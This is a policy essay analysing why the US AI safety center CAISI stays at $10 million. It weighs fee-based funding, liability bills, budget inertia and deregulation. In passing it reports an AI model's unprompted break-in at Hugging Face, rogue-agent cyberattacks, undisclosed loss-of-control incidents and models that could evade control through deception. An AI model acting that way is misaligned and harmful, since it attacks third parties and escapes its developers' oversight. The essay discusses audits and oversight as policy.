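The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, costs taxpayers little even though the government takes nuclear accidents very seriously. The law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some exempt activities, from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2025, fees covered roughly 85% of its budget of about $944 million. Owners pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly fees for reviews and inspections, including the time of the inspectors whom the NRC stations permanently at each plant.

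The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets just under half of its roughly $7 billion budget from fees, and about two-thirds of the funding for its work on human drugs. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application that relied on clinical data. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when patients and drug companies were complaining about slow reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers.

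| Agency | Share of budget from fees | What companies need its permission to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | Roughly 85% | Build or run a reactor |
| FDA | Just under half | Sell a new drug |
| CAISI | No required fees | Nothing |

Low public spending is compatible with great concern about a risk. Taxpayers cover only about $140 million of the NRC's budget, but the agency's power to shut down a reactor shows that officials worry about meltdowns. At the NRC and the FDA, however, low public spending comes with compulsory payments from companies and strict oversight, and CAISI imposes neither on AI companies.

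Developers could easily afford a fee. If six companies split the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thought CAISI might eventually need, each would pay about $16.7 million. Leading technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If that spending were $200 billion, the whole $100 million would be 0.05 percent of it.

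However, the United States doesn't always make industry pay. ABC News contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test themselves before sharing the data with the public and setting national standards.

### What a sincere supporter would favor

Anyone who sincerely thinks developers should pay ought to support at least one policy that makes them do so. There are four main candidates.

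- A fee would raise money from developers for someone else to check their work.
- Liability would make a developer compensate the people its systems harm.
- Compulsory insurance would ensure that the money for compensation exists, and insurers would charge careless companies more.
- A binding duty, such as a rule that companies must test a model before release, would make them pay for the precaution itself.

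Liability and insurance work poorly for the largest disasters. No company could pay $4.83 quadrillion, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. Nuclear power presents a milder version of this problem. Reactor owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, for a total of about $16 billion. If an accident costs more than that, Congress has to decide who pays the rest. An official who worries mainly about catastrophic loss of control should therefore prefer fees and binding duties to liability and insurance, because they cost companies money before anything goes wrong.

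The test can't identify everyone's motives. A legislator might support liability out of concern about ordinary hacking and never think about loss of control. Another might like the idea of a fee but not support one yet because nobody knows how large it should be. But officials who oppose all four policies are letting companies decide how much to pay, and the companies' own incentives lead them to pay too little.

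### The September 2026 pact

The White House has mostly relied on voluntary payment. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a safety pact. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the pact, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as a self-regulatory framework.

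The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee at each company review the results. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters that day, adding that the companies understood they had to do it. He called the pact "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

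The pact fits the developer-pays reading in one respect, since the companies pay for the controls and the audits. But it includes no fee for CAISI and creates no liability. Each company still decides how much to spend, so the pact does little to make companies account for losses that would fall on others. It might help through reputation, if auditors published embarrassing findings and customers or investors cared about them.

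Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. He said the American people were bearing the costs of the companies' unsafe decisions, which is the externality argument.

The arrangement has become somewhat firmer since September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, in addition to the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports also sounded more like an order than a request. The pact leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

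Informal pressure may go further than the text of the pact. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If companies already feel unable to release a model without informal approval from the White House, the delays are a real burden on them. But an unwritten veto gives developers little guidance about which precautions they must pay for, and it gives people harmed by an AI system no right to compensation.

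Officials' stated reasons for preferring voluntary measures also have little to do with who should pay. In May 2026 Trump canceled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed in June set up a voluntary process for companies to share their most advanced models. Concern about slowing companies down fits the deregulation reading better, because it is equally a reason not to make developers pay and a reason to avoid public oversight.

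### Liability proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress do pass the test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a law, OpenAI could owe damages for its model's break-in at Hugging Face, for example. Hugging Face had not asked the model to do anything, and OpenAI had not told it to attack Hugging Face.

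The effect would depend on the standard of liability. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a court may have little idea what that means for a new kind of AI agent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. It then has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have known to require, and to deploy fewer agents if they remain dangerous.

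The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed a strict liability law for the most advanced models. It would cancel any contract that makes someone else cover the developer's losses, so developers could not shift those losses to their customers. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering their injury, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. The group argues that the law would push developers to make models safe before release.

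Senators from both parties have used the same reasoning. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on September 30, the day after the White House pact, senators pushed for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to stop cyberattacks by rogue agents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also considered a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

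None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Still, the proposals, like the agencies' guidance on control incidents, are decent evidence that their sponsors expect AI systems to act against their makers' wishes.

They are much weaker evidence that the developer-pays view explains CAISI's budget. It would explain the budget only if the people who want companies to pay were also keeping the center small, but the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want the center to grow. Their draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which the center could hardly do on $10 million a year. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*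 (2026), an announcement from her office. Maloy, the Republican, wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" and wanted outsiders to check it.

So the officials who most clearly want developers to pay also want a stronger public overseer, while the White House prefers voluntary commitments. The appropriators who set CAISI's funding may think developers should pay, but they did not offer any of these proposals as a reason to spend less. A bill that charged companies for CAISI's work and cut its appropriation by the same amount would be much better evidence that this view explains the low spending.

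### What companies already pay for

AI companies spend money on safety by employing researchers to study how models behave, paying people to attack their models before release, and monitoring models in use. They also lose revenue when they delay a model for safety reasons. The day before the pact, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all.

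In autumn 2026 two companies also let outside assessors work on the inside. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

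OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them when it dislikes what they find, but AI companies let the assessors in voluntarily. Developers may also be paying little for the assessors. In earlier evaluations, METR took no fees from AI companies and accepted only free model access and computing credits, so donors covered much of the cost of checking the developers' products.

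No leading developer publishes an audited figure for its total safety spending. Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies' public promises are also a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling future superintelligent systems. The team responsible broke up less than a year later, and former staff told reporters that it had never received close to that share.

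A smaller figure that is easier to verify is the fund for outside safety research that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started with philanthropists in October 2023. It began with a little over $10 million, about the same as one year of CAISI's budget. Total spending inside the companies is surely far larger. A single developer with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing, would spend ten times what CAISI does.

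Officials relying on companies to pay for safety work would presumably want to know how much those companies spend. Requiring developers to report their safety spending would cost the government almost nothing, but that requirement is not among the steps in the pact that Rugaber and colleagues describe.

By August 2026 OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The company may simply think the center does useful work. It would also benefit, because a public tester would examine its rivals too, and a favorable government evaluation would reassure customers more than OpenAI's own claims. Taxpayers would also cover work that OpenAI might otherwise have to fund itself. An offer to pay a fee would have been a more persuasive sign of concern. Whatever OpenAI's motive, an official who keeps CAISI small so that developers will pay is refusing the company's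 request without asking it for anything.

### Can checkers be independent if companies pay them?

Critics of the developer-pays approach object that people rarely give bad news to a client who can replace them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for services other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's debts. An AI company that chooses its own safety auditor could pick a lenient one or limit what the auditor sees.

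Many advocacy groups share this concern. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and others wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They said developers had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models, and they asked for mandatory, independent audits.

The usual reply is that companies can pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector, as reactor owners do with the NRC. A drug company pays its fee when it applies, before it knows whether the FDA will approve the drug, so no single company can withhold payment over an unwelcome decision. The FDA still faces some pressure from the industry, which negotiates the agency's review deadlines with it every five years as part of renewing the fees.

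An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the arrangement matters a great deal. Polluting factories there had to submit audits of their emissions, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

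Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating auditors from the factories. Measuring smoke is also far easier than measuring whether an AI agent would evade its operators, so repeat checks might catch fewer mistakes in AI audits.

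Congress could adopt a similar design for AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a draft federal bill under which CAISI would set up and run regular audits by independent companies. CAISI could license the auditors, assign them to developers and repeat a sample of their tests. A fee on developers could cover the cost. CAISI would still need enough expert staff of its own to notice a bad audit. The arrangement for the auditors that the six companies must hire by the end of December is closer to Gujarat's old system, because each company selects and pays its own.

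## Slow budgeting in Congress as an explanation

CAISI would need more staff to run audits like those in Gujarat. Two presidents have asked Congress for more money for NIST's AI work, but Congress has kept CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. If inertia is the explanation, this has little to do with AI. Appropriators set thousands of funding levels every year, starting from the previous year's, so most small programs' budgets stay the same.

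### Two theories of how budgets change

Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic account in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). A federal budget is too complicated for anyone to reconsider from scratch each year, so officials treat last year's sum as a base and argue about small changes to it. In its simplest form this theory, incrementalism, has two rules:

request = β × last year's appropriation + a random shock

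appropriation = α × this year's request + a random shock

β reflects how much more than last year's money an agency usually asks for, and α is the share of a request that Congress usually grants. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky tested rules of this kind on 56 nondefense agencies from 1947 to 1963, and the rules fit most of them closely. They also found breaks, when an agency's β or α suddenly changed.

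If an agency always asks for 10% more than it last received, and Congress always grants 95% of the request, the agency's budget grows by 4.5% a year. At that pace CAISI would take about 23 years to go from $10 million to $27 million, the sum the president has requested for fiscal 2027. It would take 52 years to reach the $100 million that Representative Obernolte had in mind.

Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp objected in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* (1973) that steady agency totals can hide strong priorities. They found that funding for individual programs within the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell much more than the agency's total suggested. CAISI is a small unit within NIST, so incrementalism could describe NIST's budget well and still be wrong about CAISI's.

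The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner tried to explain the breaks as well as the stability. They compared yearly percentage changes in dozens of categories of federal spending since the 1940s. If each change were the sum of many small, independent adjustments, a graph of the changes would look like a bell curve. The actual graph has a tall, narrow peak of very small changes and far more huge changes than a bell curve would have. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of long stability and rare jumps punctuated equilibrium.

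Their explanation is that Congress can deal with only a few subjects at a time, and a change needs the agreement of subcommittees, party leaders, both chambers and usually the president. Concern about a problem can therefore grow for years without affecting spending on it, then raise that spending sharply once enough people are paying attention. Counterterrorism funding after September 11 is an example.

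On this theory, a few years of flat funding are weak evidence of what officials believe. Suppose a small program has a 10% chance of a jump in funding each year if officials are worried about the danger it addresses, and a 2% chance if they are not. The chance of three flat years is then 73% if they are worried and 94% if they are not. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would, after three flat years, be only 56% confident that officials were not worried.

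But punctuated equilibrium doesn't predict when a jump will come, so its supporters can reconcile it with almost any budget. Testing whether inertia explains CAISI's funding requires looking at what Congress did each year and how similar programs fared.

### Requests and results since fiscal 2024

The table shows the total for NIST at each stage, and the amounts requested and enacted for CAISI where known.

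| Fiscal year | President's request | House and Senate drafts | Enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Biden: about $1.6 billion for NIST and nothing for CAISI, which did not exist yet | Both written before CAISI existed | $1.46 billion, with up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2025 | Biden: about $1.5 billion, including $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | Neither reached a floor vote | $1.16 billion, with $10 million for CAISI |
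| 2026 | Trump: $831.9 million | House $1.28 billion, Senate $1.61 billion | $1.85 billion, with up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2027 | Trump: $853.9 million, with $27 million for CAISI | House $1.30 billion, Senate $1.1 billion | Nothing final; a stopgap lasts until December 11 |

Congress can fund something new quickly. The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023, and Congress gave it its own budget line four months later. Slow budgeting therefore doesn't explain why the center's funding started at $10 million in 2024, though it can explain why it stayed there.

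Slow budgeting is a much better explanation for 2025. Biden had asked for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, including the new center. Congress never finished the regular spending bills, and in March 2025 it passed a stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year. The stopgap kept most programs at their 2024 funding level and dropped the local projects that members of Congress choose. It also left out Biden's increase, along with many other requests unrelated to AI.

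In 2026 Congress did negotiate a full bill, but total funding barely changed. The president had asked for 18% less than the 2025 total for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, but Congress provided $82.6 billion, 0.2% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

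Both chambers had rejected the cuts to NIST from the start. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that House appropriators proposed raising the agency's budget by nearly $123 million when the administration wanted to cut it by $325 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed even more. In the 1966 model, Congress trims what agencies request, but in 2026 it gave NIST more than twice what the president had asked for. The previous year's budget was still the base, and the president's request had little effect on the result.

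Several other small budgets were as flat as CAISI's. Manufacturing USA, a NIST program that supports research institutes for industry, received $37 million in both 2025 and 2026. The president requested the same amount for 2027, and House appropriators agreed. The budget of the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios directs, has been about $8 million since 2025, and he asked for no more in 2027, according to the House Science Committee. That flat request is weak evidence that Kratsios doesn't believe in science policy.

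### The request to raise CAISI to $27 million

The 2027 request would make large rather than incremental changes, cutting NIST by 54% while more than doubling CAISI's budget. The 54% is somewhat misleading, because two-thirds of the reduction comes from removing local projects that members of Congress add and presidents don't normally request. Without those projects the cut is 28%, and more than half of that comes from closing a program that helps small manufacturers. Within NIST, AI would gain $17 million, while quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million.

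Official documents differ slightly on CAISI's total. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows it rising from $11 million to $28 million, while the House Science Committee gives $27 million. The difference appears to be about $1 million in routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget, which the committee counts separately from CAISI's expansion. The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions at NIST.

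Kratsios testified about the request on July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. When he told Obernolte that CAISI could use more resources, he was supporting an increase the White House had already requested. He said the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more at private companies. FedScoop reports that he wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty", which would take money.

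His testimony is good evidence that at least one senior official thinks $10 million is too little. It also fits the inertia explanation, since Congress had not changed the sum. But the White House could have asked for a much larger CAISI if it wanted one, and slow budgeting in Congress can't explain why the president asked for only $27 million when Obernolte's estimate was about $100 million.

The drafts for 2027 leave CAISI's prospects unclear. House appropriators would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than in 2026 but within 1% of the president's request. They could fit CAISI's increase into that total if they accepted most of the president's cuts to other research. The Senate Appropriations Committee says in the introduction to its November statement that it supports AI research at NIST, along with quantum science and weather research, but this general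 support doesn't commit it to any sum for CAISI. Negotiators can still change both chambers' figures in a final deal.

### How long a new danger takes to reach the budget

Federal budgeting would react slowly to loss-of-control risk even if every official were alarmed. The president sent Congress the 2027 budget request, including NIST's, in April 2026. The House committee's report on its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated May 15. In June, NIST was already preparing its 2028 request. OpenAI's disclosure came in July, so the first regular request that agencies could prepare with that incident in mind is for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, more than 14 months after the disclosure.

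Congress can act sooner by changing a bill already in progress, but the 2027 bills were late too. In June, Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations* reported that the House committee had approved eleven of the twelve bills and the Senate committee none. Federal Budget IQ already expected stopgap funding to begin in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill covering NIST until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The text is a draft for the committee's own use, and its heading still gives the month as June.

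Under the current stopgap, CAISI has about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, if it spends at last year's rate. The administration has reportedly suggested extending the stopgap to March 31, while some Democrats want it to end in February, according to Trapnell. If the stopgap lasted until the end of March and Congress then approved the full $27 million, CAISI would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the year and have $22 million for the second. NIST can generally carry research money into the next year, so CAISI wouldn't have to rush to spend it, but it would start hiring the new staff six months late.

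The disputes that cause these delays are mostly about other subjects. Four senators said in November that any short-term deal must restrict spending on the war in Iran. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) explains that the summer's negotiations stalled over a rule that would have required political appointees to approve federal grants. CAISI can therefore lose a funding increase, or wait months for it, because of disputes unrelated to AI.

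However, the Senate's version of the stopgap included exceptions for food assistance, disaster relief, Navy shipbuilding and the FBI's preparations for the 2028 Olympics. The same regular spending bill funds the FBI and CAISI, and the senators unveiled their draft less than two weeks after Kratsios testified. Roll Call mentions no exception for CAISI. Negotiators have a reason to keep such lists short, because every exception encourages other agencies to ask for one. They also left out a White House request for $1 billion to start building battleships, so omission from a stopgap does not prove that officials don't believe in a program.

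### Bills that would authorize more

Members of Congress outside the appropriations committees have proposed authorizing more money. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called that funding "insufficient" when he offered his $100 million amendment. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, because the right numbers weren't yet clear.

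He had real doubts about the right sum and wasn't using them to hide a lack of votes. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, and Brian Babin, its Republican chairman, wanted more than $20 million. They put off the decision until the bill is closer to a vote in the full House. Meanwhile, members agreed by voice vote to give CAISI the added task of assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting. That work could bear directly on loss of control if AI systems start to improve their successors with little human involvement.

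Obernolte has also worked on broader legislation. MeriTalk reported that he planned to introduce a Great American AI Act that would make CAISI's work on evaluations and standards permanent. He and Representative Lori Trahan have led a draft framework that would establish CAISI in law, set safety provisions for the most advanced models, limit many state AI laws and provide for monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. A package like this is harder to pass than a bill about CAISI alone, because someone who wants a bigger testing center may strongly oppose limits on state laws.

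None of these bills would provide money, because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay it out only under an appropriation. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 but appropriators repeated last year's figure, CAISI would get $10 million of the $20 million the bill authorizes.

Congress doesn't need the bill to increase CAISI's funding, either, since it has funded the center for three years without a law establishing it. An authorization would still make the center harder for a future president to close and give its supporters an official figure to cite. But the figure in H.R. 9363 is $7 million below the president's request, so appropriators who wanted to spend less could cite it too.

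The authorizing bills are therefore better evidence of what science committee members want than of what Congress will fund. They give some support to the slow-budgeting explanation, because they show that some members support the spending but can't change the budget themselves.

### What grew in the same bill

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office, is a useful comparison with CAISI because both are part of the Commerce Department. The same subcommittees write both budgets in the same bill, with the same delays. If slow budgeting alone explained CAISI's flat funding, the bureau's budget should have been flat too.

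Congress held the bureau's budget at $191 million in fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. It raised the budget to $235 million in 2026, and that $44 million increase was more than four times CAISI's entire budget. For 2027 the president requested $450 million, an increase of 91.5%. House appropriators matched the request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate's figure at $414.2 million.

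This is the kind of jump that Jones and Baumgartner describe. It is also a reason not to read too much into a flat budget, since the bureau's budget stayed the same for three years, as CAISI's has, right before it jumped.

But the comparison also weakens the inertia explanation, because Congress found the extra money in a bill whose total barely grew. In its summary of the 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee says the bureau's increase is meant to support the president's export control strategy. The president wants an increase of about $16 million for CAISI, less than a tenth of the $215 million he wants for the bureau. Appropriators could surely find the money for CAISI too if it mattered as much to them.

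The bureau does have some advantages that make a budget increase easier to obtain, which helps explain why its budget grew first. It has its own account in the appropriations act, so every member can see its total, whereas the amount for CAISI appears only in a companion document. The bureau also enforces laws that Congress passed, and its supporters can point to smuggled chips. CAISI's voluntary tests rarely produce anything as easy to explain to voters, who tend to overlook prevention anyway.

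A closer match for CAISI may be the National AI Research Resource, a small program that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Like CAISI, it is recent, having started as a pilot in 2024, and had no law of its own. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the 2026 bill gave it $30 million in new money, three times CAISI's limit in the same bill. Its main purpose is to help more people build and study AI, though some of them may use it for safety research.

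### Projects chosen by members

Spending on members' local projects is another test of the slow-budgeting explanation, and it comes from NIST's research account, which also pays for CAISI. The account rose from $857.2 million in 2025 to $1,249.2 million in 2026. MacKenzie described NIST's funding as a "major increase", but projects chosen by members accounted for all of the growth in the research account. Those projects received $405.3 million, up from nothing the year before, while money for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

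In a single year, appropriators added 40 times CAISI's budget to the account that funds the center, but none of the added money went to CAISI. About 4% of the money for members' projects would have covered the increase that the president requested for CAISI a few months later, and 22% would have raised its budget to $100 million.

A member of Congress who sponsors a project for a local university can announce it at home and will notice if it disappears from the bill. Extra money for CAISI gives no particular member a building or a grant to announce. The difference in funding may therefore reflect members' interest in their own districts more than any judgment about AI.

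The jump from zero also makes the projects look newer than they are. Congress funded such projects in 2024, dropped them in the 2025 stopgap, and brought them back when it returned to writing regular bills. Restoring a familiar practice is easier than expanding a program that many members have never heard of. In that sense, even the $405.3 million fits a budget process that tends to repeat past decisions. But that spending still shows that tight limits didn't force Congress to hold CAISI at $10 million.

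### Inertia or priority

Slow budgeting explains CAISI's flat budget better in some years than in others. It explains fiscal 2025 well, since a full-year stopgap would have blocked most increases whatever officials thought about AI. It also explains the first months of fiscal 2027. It is less convincing for fiscal 2026, when appropriators negotiated a full bill and raised funding for other programs.

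Even in 2026, negotiators may not have deliberately decided CAISI's funding. The joint statement gave a figure for NIST's AI work as a whole, so somebody considered the subject. But with tens of billions of dollars to divide, negotiators could easily have repeated the center's $10 million limit without asking whether it was enough. They did not simply repeat the export-control bureau's earlier funding, because the White House and both parties in Congress cared about China's access to chips. Nobody with a vote on the final figure seems to have cared as much about CAISI.

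Inertia and low priority therefore work together to keep funding from changing. Under the budget process, a program needs a certain level of support before its funding changes, and CAISI did not reach it in 2026. That shows only that the appropriators' support fell short, not why. They may have been occupied with other matters, which is inertia in the strict sense, but they may instead have doubted the risk, expected companies to pay, or disliked the idea of a larger regulator.

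Slow budgeting is also a poor explanation for the funding gap as a whole. The White House announced the Genesis Mission, which draws on other agencies' budgets, without waiting for a new appropriation. The $10 million limit on CAISI applies to NIST, but it doesn't stop NSF or the Energy Department from using some of their research budgets to study how to keep AI agents under control. If officials wanted to spend much more on that problem, they could begin before Congress passed a new spending bill.

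## Deliberate deregulation as an explanation

Some officials who could spend more on AI safety may choose not to because they want the government to do less about AI. Under this explanation, keeping CAISI small serves that aim, because a center with few staff will find fewer problems that could be used to argue for new rules.

### What counts as deregulation

Narrowly defined, deregulation means repealing or relaxing rules that limit what private companies may do. The federal government had few rules on advanced AI to begin with, so people who use the word about AI usually also mean keeping new rules from taking effect. A government can deregulate by repealing its own rules, blocking its states' rules (preemption), or leaving an agency in place without enough money, staff or authority to do its job.

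Repeals and preemption leave clear evidence, such as a signed order or a recorded vote. A weak agency is harder to interpret because its small budget can result from neglect, thrift or hostility.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people win open disputes and also keep other disputes from starting. They called the second outcome a nondecision. Matthew Crenson later found a likely case in two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not adopt one until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company hardly had to lobby, because people in Gary expected it to object and did not raise the issue.

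This idea is too easy to apply, because governments fail to do countless things and a researcher can call any of them a nondecision. Researchers usually address this by looking for someone who raised an issue and someone else who stopped them. CAISI's budget is a poor example by that standard, because Representative Obernolte's bill and the president's request both put it in front of Congress. The center's test results are a better candidate, because officials who keep them private deprive outsiders of facts they would need to argue for rules.

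Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, described a related process called policy drift in 2004. A policy drifts when it stays the same while the world changes, and so achieves less. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2025 inflation had removed about a third of its value, although Congress never voted to cut it.

CAISI's funding may have drifted too. If the center could test four models a year, it would cover half of them when companies released eight, but only an eighth when they released 32, even if its budget stayed the same. But drift is a deliberate policy only when officials know about the growing gap, have a workable way to close it, and block that fix; otherwise it is inertia.

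### The repealed order and the renamed institute

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that trained the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. It defined such models to include those that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and those that could evade human control through deception.

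This repeal is strong evidence for the deregulation explanation because the others don't fit it well. The reporting duty cost taxpayers little and made companies do the work, so someone who wanted developers to pay for safety should have kept it. Slow budgeting had nothing to do with it. But the repeal doesn't show what Trump thought of the passage on human control, because Biden's order also covered subjects such as immigration and housing discrimination, and Trump's replacement order three days later objected to "engineered social agendas" in AI.

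The US AI Safety Institute continued after the repeal, but on June 3, 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become CAISI, which the department called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

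Observers disagreed about what the institute's new name meant. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name.

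The center's priorities mostly support Carvao. In March 2026, it told NIST's advisory committee that its five priorities were spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI sell abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. None of these is about keeping AI under human control, though secure deployment could include it.

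MacKenzie's view fits the center's daily work better, since testing continued and some of the staff stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, was still the center's head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An administration determined to end research on loss of control would be unlikely to have left him in that post.

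### Overriding state laws

States have gone further than Congress in regulating AI. A California law from 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, including deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. If the federal government overrode this law without replacing it, it would remove one of the few binding American rules that mention loss of control.

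In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Still, the vote suggests that many of the legislators who set CAISI's budget did not want to block state rules in that form.

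The White House kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to do it. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as one of the officials pressing for federal preemption.

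Preemption doesn't always mean less regulation, since someone who fears loss of control could prefer one strict federal law to fifty different state laws. The ten-year ban offered no federal safety rules in exchange, while the draft framework from Obernolte and Trahan combines limits on state laws with safety provisions. The ban is therefore much better evidence of a wish to deregulate. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the draft's limits too broad, which nearly ended its chances in this Congress.

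### CAISI's troubles in 2026

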